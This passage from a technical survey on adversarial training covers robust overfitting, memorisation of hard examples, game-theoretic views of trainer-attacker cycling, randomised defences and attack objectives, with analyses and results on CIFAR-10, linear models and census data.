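|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
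| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The timing of the decline in robustness suggests that the learning rate is involved. Smoother schedules made the decline more gradual but didn't prevent it, and they lowered peak robustness. Wider networks were more robust at the peak and at the end of training, but robustness still fell significantly between the two at every width.

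### What early stopping recovers

The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out data. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose the epoch and reached 53.1% robust test accuracy with a ResNet-18. Choosing the epoch on the test set would have given 53.3%.

Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress of later methods. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES on the same architecture and test attack. Researchers had generally seen the TRADES result as a substantial improvement over PGD training. That result also depended on an early checkpoint, and robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end. The 45.8% PGD baseline for gradually stronger and friendly attacks may likewise be low partly because training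 ran too long.

### Memorising the hardest examples

One explanation is that the network first learns features that carry over to new images, then memorises the training images it could not learn that way. Lee and Chung looked for such images in CIFAR-10 by training 60 ResNet-18 networks with six methods. They found 5,217 of the 50,000 training images that every network still got wrong when its robust accuracy peaked. For a much larger Wide ResNet the number was 1,559, so which images are hard depends on the network.

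They then built training sets from images that all the networks had learned and replaced up to 20% of them with hard ones. Robust overfitting worsened as they included more hard images. This is better evidence than a correlation, although each replacement also removed a learnable image.

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, explain why memorisation is an easy way to reduce the robust training loss. If a network is accurate on clean inputs but not robust, correcting its output only within distance $\varepsilon$ of each training example makes it resist every attack on the training data. Clean test inputs rarely fall inside these small regions, so clean accuracy stays high, but the corrections don't protect new inputs from attack. For $n$ examples with $d$ coordinates, the corrections need roughly $nd$ extra parameters, whereas a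 network that is robust on new data needs, in the worst case, a number of parameters exponential in $d$.

They also prove that gradient adversarial training can find such a solution. In their data, one patch of each input contains a signal of strength $\alpha$, and the other patches contain random noise. The training attacker may change only the signal patch and can almost cancel the signal. For example, an attack of size $\varepsilon = 9$ reduces a signal of strength $\alpha = 10$ to 1. With a cubic activation function, the attacked patch then contributes a thousandth as much to the growth of the signal weights as the clean patch. The training loss also includes the clean inputs, from which the network learns part of the signal. The network then fits the attacked inputs by memorising the noise. Robust training error and clean test error both approach zero, but robust test error is at least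 about one half.

In a simulation with 20 training inputs, the network had 100% robust accuracy on the training data but 17.5% on test data, where its clean accuracy was 98.5%. However, the attack radius equalled the signal strength, so the attacker could erase the signal and no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust test accuracy. In the theory, the training attacker also cannot change the noise, which makes memorisation unusually easy.

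Fu and Wang (2023) object in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* that this account does not explain why a network loses robustness it already had. Lee and Chung's theory comes closer to explaining this loss. In their theory, the robust test error goes to zero if every training example contains a signal the network can represent. If a few examples lack such a signal, the network eventually memorises their noise, and an attacker can use the memorised pattern to overpower the signal in new inputs.

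### Flat at the training points, steep between them

Kernel regression shows another way in which fitting attacked data can backfire. Suppose the true function is $y = x$ and the training inputs are $-1$ and $1$. A straight line fits both points with a slope of 1, but an attacker can still change its predictions by moving the inputs. To remove nearly all of this loss, the function must be flat around each training point. The cubic

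$$f(x) = \tfrac12(3x - x^3)$$

passes through both points with a slope of zero. Between them it has to climb faster, and at $x = 0$ its slope is 1.5. It is therefore less accurate than the line on new inputs, and near the middle an attacker can change its predictions more.

*Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (Zhang and Li, 2023) analyses this effect for small $\varepsilon$ when training includes a penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$. If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon^2$, the fitted function is almost flat at the training points and can be steep elsewhere. If $\lambda$ is much larger than $\varepsilon^2$ but still small, the attack hardly affects the fit. For two nearby training points and a linear true function, the paper proves that some $\lambda$ of order $\varepsilon^2$ gives a lower test error and a smaller maximum slope than either extreme.

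Stopping training early can have the same effect as the penalty. In a simulation with 50 training points and no penalty, the test error fell to 0.136 after 1,000 iterations and rose to 0.151 after 30,000. The largest slope rose by 24% over the same period. The test error is for clean inputs, and the slope is a proxy for robustness. When Zhang and Li trained on MNIST with random noise in place of an attack, even the weakest penalties beat ordinary kernel regression, which the theory did not predict.

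### Very wide networks and a vanishing attack

Fu and Wang study the lazy regime, where the network is almost linear in its weights. Let $r(t)$ be the list of errors on the clean training inputs at time $t$, and let $K$ be the matrix of the neural tangent kernel. With squared loss, ordinary training gives

$$r(t) = e^{-Kt}\,r(0),$$

and their version of adversarial training gives

$$r(t) = e^{-K\,\Xi(t)}\,r(0).$$

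In the infinite-width limit, $\Xi(t)$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries act as effective training times, one for each training example and output. If the attack doubles the error on an example, that example's effective time increases twice as fast. Partway through training, these differences produce a different function from ordinary training. But if the attack is weak enough and all the effective times grow without bound, both exponentials go to zero and both procedures end at the same function, so long adversarial training would lose everything the attack had contributed.

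This limit depends on how Fu and Wang model the attacker. Their attacker follows the gradient of the squared loss for a fixed time, with no bound on the radius. That gradient is zero once the clean error is zero, so the attack weakens as the network fits the data. An attacker with a fixed radius could still cause errors, as in Sabelli's linear regression. Robust accuracy also falls much less in real networks. The CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues ended at 48.6% robust accuracy, whereas ordinary training typically leaves it near zero.

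Using 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, Fu and Wang chose the clock values directly by minimising the robust loss on held-out images. At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, an infinitely wide five-layer network with these values reached 29.0% robust accuracy, compared with 16.2% for the ordinary solution and 28.7% for adversarial training of a finite network. The experiment shows that suitable clocks can provide robustness, but it does not show that long training with a fixed-radius attack removes it.

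### Sharpness and shortage of data

Growing sharpness is another proposed cause. If a small change in the weights raises the robust loss a lot, a small mismatch between training and test data might do the same. This explanation has weaker support than memorisation, because the curvature measurements of Liu and colleagues and of Feng and Paudice seem to conflict, and neither set shows whether sharpness rises as robust test accuracy falls.

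The evidence that a shortage of data explains robust overfitting is stronger. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the peak robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose to 59.8%, and they saw no severe robust overfitting. Accuracy still varied so much between late epochs that the average at the end was only 52.9%. This explanation overlaps with memorisation, since a larger dataset is harder to memorise.

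### Linear models overfit too

Robust overfitting can also occur in convex problems. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) trained logistic regression against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with 1,000 examples and 8,000 Gaussian features. Only the first feature determined the label, and there were no labelling errors. Continuing to train after robust training accuracy reached 100% substantially increased both the clean and the robust test error. Stopping early avoided this in their simulations. They also derived formulas for very large datasets, which predict that a penalty on squared weights has the same benefit.

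A linear model with weight only on the first feature can memorise a training example by adding a small multiple $c$ of that input to its weights, with the label as the sign. This raises the example's signed score by about $8{,}000\,c$, because the input has a squared length of about 8,000. It also adds up to about $6{,}400\,c$ to $\|w\|_1$, so an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can lower every score by up to $640\,c$ more than before. The memorised example still gains far more than it loses, but a new input is exposed to the same extra reduction and its average gain is close to zero.

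Gradient adversarial training favours this trade in the long run because it converges to the robust maximum-margin direction, which depends on the hardest training examples. Convergence to that direction can therefore make the classifier less robust on new data. Donhauser and colleagues also tried attacks that could never move an input across the true boundary, and the overfitting persisted. Their explanation is that a penalty keeps the weights sparser, and their evidence for it comes from simulations.

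Noisy labels make exact fitting more dangerous. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study every method that fits such data exactly, whatever its training algorithm. Without an attacker, an exact fit can be harmless, because the function may have a narrow spike at each noisy training point that new inputs almost never hit. An attacker can move a nearby input onto the spike. If $\xi_i$ is the label noise at training input $x_i$, this adds a term of order

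$$\mathbb{E}\,\max_{i\,:\,\|x_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\,\xi_i^2$$

to the smallest achievable robust error, averaged over new inputs $x$. More data puts more spikes within the attacker's reach. With Gaussian noise, the expected largest squared noise is about 8 times the variance among 100 points and about 16 times among 10,000. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. Extra data can therefore hurt a method that insists on fitting every noisy label.

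Overtraining can reduce robustness even with unlimited data and no memorisation. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, study ordinary gradient descent, with no attacker during training. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1 and the true weight vector $w_0$ has length 1. Starting from zero, training passes through the weights $a\,w_0$ as $a$ rises from 0 to 1. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, the expected robust squared error is

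$$(1-a)^2 + 2\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;a(1-a) + \varepsilon^2a^2.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, the adversarial error starts at 1, falls to 0.90 at $a = \tfrac12$ and returns to 1 when the model fits the clean data perfectly. For any Gaussian features and any $\ell_2$ radius, stopping training at the right moment provably gives an adversarial error at most 1.69 times the lowest possible for a linear model.

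Early stopping can fail when the attacker can move some features much farther than others. Suppose $w_0 = (0.1, 1)$, and the attacker can move the first feature by up to 10 or the second by up to 0.1, with the usual elliptical trade-off between them. The model $(0, 1)$ ignores the vulnerable feature and has a robust error of 0.036. Gradient descent increases both weights in proportion, so the robust error never drops below 0.91. Scetbon and Dohmatob solve this by rescaling the features to match the attack, which makes gradient descent learn them at different speeds.

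### Other remedies

Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to compare early stopping with standard remedies for overfitting. These included cutout, which hides a square of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
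| $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the extra images raised the peak by much, and they still needed early stopping. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling experiments with synthetic images support this finding. Their record network also used weight averaging, which replaces the current weights with an average over recent updates, but their result does not isolate its effect. Weight perturbation addresses sharpness directly. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the robust loss, which favours flatter solutions.

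In Lee and Chung's 2026 measurements of adversarial distillation, robust test accuracy fell an average of 7.2 points from its peak across five distillation methods when the teacher was confident on the hard images. When the teacher was uncertain on them, robust accuracy fell only 0.5 points, and final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.6% instead of 40.7%. The two teachers also differed in architecture and training, but in a wider collection of teachers, uncertainty on hard images was again associated with more robust students.

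### How far apart are training and test robustness?

A large enough network can fit attacked training data almost perfectly. When Li and Li widened a Wide ResNet tenfold, its robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images rose from 64.2% to 99.6%. In a separate experiment, Rice and colleagues trained a network for a long time, and it correctly classified fewer than half of the test images under attack.

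Lee and Chung measured both quantities on the same networks. With the confident teacher, final robust accuracy was on average 53.2 points lower on test images than on training images. With the uncertain teacher, the difference was still 28.1 points, even though robust overfitting had almost disappeared. Preventing the late decline therefore does not eliminate the gap, and a converged robust training loss is a poor guide to how robust the network will be on new images.

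## Would an attacker that is not greedy, or a learner with memory, do better?

In the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, an attacker who is not greedy can end the cycling in one round. The equilibrium attack cancels the mean of each non-robust feature. It depends on the class means but not on the current weights, so a trainer who knows the means can apply it once, fit an SVM and obtain the equilibrium classifier. Deep networks have no such formula, so the players have to search for a good attack by playing repeatedly, and the outcome depends on how much of the earlier play they take into account.

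### Averages can settle while the players keep moving

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Suppose the attacker wins if the coins match and the trainer wins if they differ. With 1 for heads and $-1$ for tails, the trainer's loss is $w\delta$. If the players alternate best responses, they cycle forever, but each shows heads exactly half the time, which matches the equilibrium strategy.

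The averages match the equilibrium here because the game is symmetric. In the one-feature SVM example, the refitted weight alternates between $-1$ and $\tfrac13$, so it averages $-\tfrac13$, but the equilibrium weight is 0.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player gives the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves instead of the last move. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average strategies approach equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves. In matching pennies, the players still switch between heads and tails forever, but in longer and longer runs, and each player's share of heads tends to one half.

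No-regret learning generalises this idea. Let $r_w$ and $r_\delta$ be the average regrets of trainer and attacker after $T$ rounds, each measured against the best fixed choice in hindsight, and let $\bar w$ be the average of the trainer's weights. If the loss $f$ is convex in the weights, then

$$\max_\delta f(\bar w,\delta) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t} f(w_t,\delta_t) + r_\delta \;\le\; \min_w \max_\delta f(w,\delta) + r_w + r_\delta.$$

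So the averaged model is nearly optimal if both regrets are small. A greedy attacker never has positive regret, because no other attack would have done better in any round. But the refitting trainer has high regret. In the one-feature example, its hinge loss alternates between 4 and $\tfrac43$, while a constant weight of 0 would have given a loss of 1 in every round.

Players can have low regret without settling on a strategy. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who choose probabilities for their moves by maximising their total past payoff minus a penalty that keeps the probabilities from jumping to extremes. In continuous time, each player's average regret falls like $1/t$. But if the game has an equilibrium that gives every move a positive probability, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting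 point infinitely often.

Matching pennies shows how. Let $w$ and $\delta$ now be the probability of heads minus the probability of tails for each player. With a penalty on squared probabilities and suitable units of time, the players follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\delta, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} = w,$$

as long as neither reaches a limit. The quantity $w^2+\delta^2$ then never changes, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. The same cycling occurs if they use different penalties, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues extend the result to networks of competing players.

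Making the attacker less greedy can therefore make convergence worse. Against a greedy attacker, the trainer's worst-case loss in this game is $|w|$, and gradient steps that shrink at a suitable rate bring $w$ to 0. If the attacker and trainer both learn in the same gradual way, their strategies circle forever, and only the average is useful.

### The one-feature example with memory

Suppose the trainer in the one-feature SVM example stores the attacked data from every round and refits on all of it. Let $p$ be the fraction of stored data with signed feature $-1$; the rest has signed feature 3. The trainer minimises

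$$p\max(0, 1+w) + (1-p)\max(0, 1-3w) + \tfrac{0.1}{2}w^2.$$

Between $-1$ and $\tfrac13$ both hinges are active, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{3-4p}{0.1}.$$

If this value falls outside the range, the best weight is the nearer endpoint. A positive weight makes the attacker add data with signed feature $-1$, which raises $p$, and a negative weight lowers $p$, so $p$ is pushed towards $\tfrac34$, where the refitted weight is 0.

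The table starts with an attack on $w = \tfrac13$. At $w = 0$ all attacks are equally good, and we assume the attacker chooses $-1$.

| Attacks stored | Fraction $p$ | Refitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $-1$ |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.752 | $-0.099$ |
| 102 | 0.745 | 0.196 |
| 103 | 0.748 | 0.097 |
| 104 | 0.75 | 0 |

The weight still changes sign, but the swings shrink in proportion to $1/t$. After 1,000 rounds, the weight stays within about 0.02 of zero, and the robust hinge loss stays within about 0.03 of its minimum of 1. The stored data also average to the equilibrium attack, since a mixture of three parts $-1$ to one part 3 has mean 0.

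This result is compatible with the exponential lower bound of Charles and colleagues for trainers that remember every attack. The bound concerns how long a badly chosen sequence of separators can last. Its exponent is proportional to $d-1$, so it is trivial with a single feature. It also assumes that the data remain separable under attack, whereas here the radius is twice the margin.

In higher dimensions the penalty makes the difference, because it leaves the trainer only one best fit. After $t$ rounds, the sum of the stored penalised losses curves upwards at a rate of at least $\lambda t$. If no gradient of a single round's loss is longer than $G$, the newest attack can move the best fit by at most $G/(\lambda t)$. A standard argument from online learning then bounds the trainer's average regret by

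$$r_w \;\le\; \frac{G^2\,(1+\ln T)}{\lambda T}.$$

By the earlier inequality, the averaged weights come within this distance of the lowest penalised robust loss, even against a greedy attacker. The bound depends on the number of features only through $G$, so a penalised SVM with memory can reach a low robust loss without exponentially many rounds.

### Retraining on stored attacks in practice

Practitioners used learners with memory in security applications such as spam filtering before PGD training became standard. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) describes RAD, a method that works with any learning algorithm. It trains a classifier, computes how each spammer would alter their message to evade it, adds the altered messages to the training set, and retrains. It stops when the attacker produces nothing new. The attacker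 weighs looking harmless against how much it must change the message, rather than staying within a fixed radius.

When RAD stops, the attacks on the final classifier $\hat w$ are already in its training set. If $A(w)$ is the total loss of a classifier $w$ under attack, including any weight penalty, it follows that

$$\min_w A(w) \;\le\; A(\hat w) \;\le\; \text{training loss of } \hat w.$$

A low final training loss therefore guarantees a low loss under attack, but only if the attacker always finds the same optimal evasion, which is intractable to compute for many models. Li and colleagues also give a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for an attacker that runs a local search from several random starting points. RAD is certain to stop only if the number of possible attacks is finite, but in their experiments it stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

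The right-hand side can be far above the minimum, because it sums the losses on all stored versions of a message. RAD also stores each attack only once, whereas fictitious play counts how often each attack occurs. In the one-feature example, a trainer who kept only attacked data and discarded repeats would store $-1$ and 3 once each. The fraction $p$ would stay at one half, and training would stop cycling but settle on the wrong model, $w = \tfrac13$, with a robust hinge loss of $\tfrac43$.

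On the Enron email dataset with 30 binary features, RAD performed nearly as well as a method that minimises the attacked loss by mixed-integer programming, and it was much faster. The mixed-integer method cannot handle more than about 30 features.

### When does an equilibrium require randomness?

Averaging over past attacks amounts to letting the attacker randomise. Whether the players must randomise depends on how the game is set up.

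In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) let the trainer choose any continuous decision function and measure loss by the error rate. Their attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input moved or for the average distance moved. The attacker therefore moves an input only if doing so can change the prediction, and then moves it to or across the decision boundary.

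Such an attack moves inputs out of a strip next to the boundary. If the classifier labels the strip positive, the attacker moves the positive inputs out, and most of those left are negative. The trainer's best reply is then to relabel the strip, which moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. This argument applies to every classifier, so no equilibrium exists without randomness.

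Without the penalty, an equilibrium can exist. Pinot and colleagues give the example of two bell-shaped classes on a line. The attacker shifts every input towards the boundary by the full radius, even where this changes no prediction. Both classes move symmetrically, so the best boundary stays where it was. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium pathological because a real attacker would not make useless changes.

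The game of Balcan and colleagues has no such penalty either, and their attacker gains under the hinge loss by shifting whole classes. It is debatable whether this attacker is realistic, but it matches standard adversarial training, which perturbs every training example.

A theorem in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* explains part of the difference. If the loss is bounded and convex in the weights, and the weights come from a convex set, then a randomising attacker who moves first can force the same loss as one who moves second, and the trainer gains nothing by randomising. In the one-feature example, the attacker can reach equilibrium by moving the signed feature to $-1$ three quarters of the time and to 3 otherwise, or by always moving it to 0, and the classifier is $w=0$ in both cases. The error rate is not convex in the weights, so the theorem does not cover the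 game of Pinot and colleagues.

When the loss is not convex, the trainer may need to randomise too. In an example from the same paper, the two classes are equally common, all negative inputs lie at 0, and positive inputs lie at $-1$ and $1$ with equal probability. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier predicts positive only below $-\tfrac12$, and the other only above $\tfrac12$. Each misclassifies a quarter of clean inputs and all attacked ones. If the trainer tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the attacker must guess whether to move the negative inputs left or right, and the error falls to 75%. If the attacker also tosses a coin to choose the direction, the trainer cannot improve, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

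The equilibrium holds only between these two classifiers. A classifier that always predicts the negative class makes errors on just 50% of inputs under any attack, so randomising over a poor set of models can be worse than using a single better model.

For a fixed list of $L$ classifiers, the worst-case loss of a mixture is convex in the mixing probabilities, even if each classifier is a deep network. Projected subgradient steps on the probabilities therefore come within

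$$2\tau + \frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}$$

of the best mixture after $T$ rounds, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\tau$ is the error in estimating the classifiers' losses under the worst attack. With ten classifiers, $M = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the second term is about 0.06. The first term is the harder one to control, because finding the worst attack on a mixture is NP-hard in general.

A second algorithm avoids that search by replacing the maximum with a smooth average over randomly sampled perturbations. Its error falls like $1/T^2$, but the smoothed problem only approximates the original. Less smoothing makes the approximation closer but requires many more samples, because the bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the amount of smoothing. For $M = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000.

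### Mixtures of deep networks

For deep networks, a trainer can keep old models as well as old attacks. Pinot and colleagues consider fictitious play too computationally demanding for image datasets, so they build a mixture of two networks instead. They train the first adversarially, attack it, and train the second normally on the attacked images. At test time, the classifier uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

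On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the mixture reached 55% accuracy against a PGD attack designed for it, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was 80%, while the single network's was 83%.

The gain in robustness is probably smaller than it looks. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first is as robust as the single network, its accuracy would fall to 42%. Even if the second never made a mistake, the mixture's expected accuracy would be at most

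$$0.8\times 42\% + 0.2\times 100\% = 53.6\%.$$

The reported 55% is above this limit, so the attack on the mixture must have failed to find stronger perturbations. The gap is larger for the strongest $\ell_2$ attack, where the same calculation gives a limit of 48% and the reported accuracy is 53%.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* reports a much smaller gain. Its method trains up to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks on the current mixture, and adjusts each network's probability in the mixture as they train. Under a strong PGD variant with 100 steps and five restarts, the mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point, with no further loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. More networks also seemed to reduce robust overfitting,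 but the evidence is weak because each setting was run only twice.

### Giving the attacker a different objective

A greedy attacker may also be maximising the wrong quantity. Training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy because the error rate has no useful gradient. The smooth loss is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so the trainer can reduce errors by minimising it. But an attacker that raises this bound does not necessarily raise the error. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the trainer and the attacker should therefore have different objectives.

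They give an example with three classes and scores

$$f(x) = (-x_2,\; -x_1,\; x_1).$$

The input $(0,-1)$ belongs to the first class and has scores $(1, 0, 0)$. The attacker may move it by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 0.8.

| Attacker maximises | Perturbation | Scores after attack | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $(0, 0.8)$ | $(0.20, 0, 0)$ | 0.97 | correct |
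| Lead of a wrong class | $(0.57, 0.57)$ | $(0.43, -0.57, 0.57)$ | 0.92 | wrong |

Cross-entropy is high when the correct class scores low compared with the other classes combined, but to cause an error, the attacker needs only one wrong class to outscore the correct one. An attack with higher loss can therefore fail even when an attack with lower loss would succeed.

This problem can arise only with three or more classes. With two, the usual losses rise whenever the signed score falls, so the perturbation that maximises the loss also causes an error if any permitted perturbation can. The problem therefore does not contribute to the cycling of the linear SVM.

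In the proposed game, the attacker maximises the lead of the best wrong class, and the trainer minimises the ordinary loss on the result:

$$\min_w \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w, x_i+\delta_i^*, y_i), \qquad \delta_i^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \max_{j\ne y_i}\big(f_j(x_i+\delta) - f_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)\big).$$

If the largest lead is positive, the attacker has found an error. If it is negative, no permitted perturbation causes an error. The game is not zero-sum because one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. The attacker is still greedy because it considers only the current model.

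An algorithm called BETA looks for $\delta^*$ by running a separate gradient attack towards each wrong class and keeping the most successful one. On CIFAR-10 that means nine attacks per image, which makes training much slower. The guarantee of finding an error assumes that each attack reaches its maximum, which gradient methods may not do on a deep network.

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and tested them with FGSM, two versions of PGD, BETA, and APGD, which sets PGD's step sizes automatically. The table gives the lowest accuracy across these attacks, both at the checkpoint chosen by early stopping and at the end of training. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified examples.

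| Training method | Early stopping | End of training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 43.64% | 39.45% | 4.19 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 43.34% | 40.97% | 2.37 |
| MART, 10 steps | 44.81% | 41.12% | 3.69 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 44.32% | 44.12% | 0.20 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 45.27% | 45.25% | 0.02 |

Robust overfitting almost disappeared with BETA, but peak robustness hardly changed. With ten steps, BETA was only 0.7 points better than PGD when both used early stopping.

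When used to test robustness, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading models and ran about five times as fast. An existing attack that also targets each wrong class did equally well or slightly better with the same number of steps. The benefit therefore seems to come from targeting the classes separately rather than from BETA's particular optimiser.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting happens because the attacker is given the wrong objective. Their results are consistent with this, but the logistic regression experiments of Donhauser and colleagues are not. Those experiments had only two classes and an exact formula for the worst perturbation, so the attacker already had the right objective, yet continued training still reduced robustness on new data. BETA may prevent the decline in deep networks for another reason, such as making the training images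 harder to memorise.

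## Is the cause convexity, or how far the model moves between attacks?

Best-response training of a linear SVM can cycle forever, while gradient adversarial training usually makes a deep network more robust. Besides convexity, the two cases differ in how much the trainer updates the model between attacks. The SVM trainer refits the model completely after each attack, whereas the deep-network trainer takes a single gradient step. The data, the perturbation radius and the attack also differ, so testing each possible cause requires a comparison that changes only that factor.

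### Several steps on the same attack

Suppose an $\ell_\infty$ attacker last attacked a linear SVM when its weights were $w_t$, and gradient steps have since moved them to $w$. On an example with a positive hinge loss, the gradient, leaving out the weight penalty, is

$$\underbrace{-yx + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_t)}_{\text{attack held fixed}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{-yx + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)}_{\text{direct robust minimisation}}.$$

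On the first step after an attack, $w = w_t$ and the two procedures use the same subgradient. They can differ only after a weight has changed sign, and the gradients then differ by $2\varepsilon$ in that coordinate. The loss the trainer sees, $L_\delta$, also falls below the robust loss:

$$0 \;\le\; L_{\text{rob}}(w) - L_\delta(w) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon\sum_{j\text{ changed sign}} |w_j| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon\,\|w-w_t\|_1.$$

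The last inequality holds because a weight that has changed sign has moved by at least its current size.

If the weights never move more than $D$ in the $\ell_1$ norm between attacks, every step satisfies the subgradient inequality for the robust loss up to an error of $2\varepsilon D$, so the usual guarantee for subgradient steps on a convex loss gets worse by at most $2\varepsilon D$. A full refit can move the weights so far that this guarantee is useless.

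The one-feature SVM example, with $\varepsilon = 2$ and a penalty of $\tfrac{0.1}{2}w^2$, shows the transition. The table gives the long-run weights at the time of each attack. The lowest possible robust hinge loss is 1.

| Steps per attack | Step size | Weights when attacked | Highest robust hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | between $-0.01$ and $0.03$ | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.001 | between $-0.01$ and $0.03$ | 1.03 |
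| 10 | 0.01 | between $-0.10$ and $0.30$ | 1.30 |
| 200 | 0.01 | about $-1$ and $0.34$ | 4.0 |
| full refit | | $-1$ and $\tfrac13$ | 4 |

Ten steps of 0.001 do no more harm than one step of 0.01, so the distance moved matters here, not the number of steps. With 200 steps of 0.01, the trainer can finish the refit, and the original cycle returns. Every row uses the same convex loss function.

Balcan and colleagues varied the number of training steps per attack on their linear classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s, with $\varepsilon = 64/255$. With one step, alternating training and direct robust minimisation had similar robust accuracy. A second step lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10 points, and two additional steps lowered it by almost 20. The one-step result, which they call surprising, follows from the gradients above, because the two procedures are the same algorithm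 when they start from the same weights.

Because the number of attacks stayed fixed, more steps per attack also meant more training in total. As a control, direct robust minimisation received the same extra steps, and its robust accuracy rose slightly. The drop was therefore caused by the old attacks rather than the longer training.

One extra step can make such a large difference because Adam moves each weight by roughly its learning rate, here 0.01, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. If all 784 weights move by 0.01, they move a total $\ell_1$ distance of 7.84, and the bound above allows a gap of 3.9 between the robust loss and the loss computed in training. That gap is large, since a classifier that ignores its input has a hinge loss of only 1.

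A similar bound holds for deep networks. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights never exceeds $G$ in length, then a worst-case attack computed at $w_t$ produces a loss at $w$ within $2G\|w-w_t\|_2$ of the worst possible there. An attack therefore stays nearly worst-case after a small change in the weights, whether or not the loss is convex. The argument needs convexity only in the next step, which uses this bound to guarantee that training approaches the minimum.

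### Attacks that never change

In the extreme case, the trainer computes the attacks once and never updates them. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tried this with a convex model, logistic regression, and a non-convex one, a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units. They trained both to predict from census records whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. The attacker could change six numerical features, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

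For the fixed set, they attacked an ordinarily trained model and added ten attacked copies of the data to the clean data. For the alternative, they recomputed the attacks throughout training. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two income classes, measured under fresh attacks on the finished model.

| Model | Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% |
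| Logistic regression | fixed attacks | 69.6% | 29.6% |
| Logistic regression | recomputed attacks | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| Network | ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% |
| Network | fixed attacks | 78.6% | 4.5% |
| Network | recomputed attacks | 77.5% | 74.2% |

Both models became more robust when trained on recomputed attacks, but far less robust than ordinary models when trained on fixed ones. The network did much worse with the fixed set, which suggests that non-convexity does not protect models from outdated attacks. One possible reason is that the perturbations reveal the label, since the attacker pushes the two classes in opposite directions. A network can learn to use this signal on attacked inputs while still classifying clean ones normally, which is harder for a linear model.

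The comparison between fixed and recomputed attacks is imperfect because the fixed set included unattacked data, whereas the other procedure trained only on attacked data. The recomputed attacks were also weaker than their nominal radius allows, because ten steps of 0.01 from the clean input can move a feature by at most 0.1. These differences apply equally to logistic regression and the network, so they do not affect the comparison between the two models.

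### One full refit of a deep network

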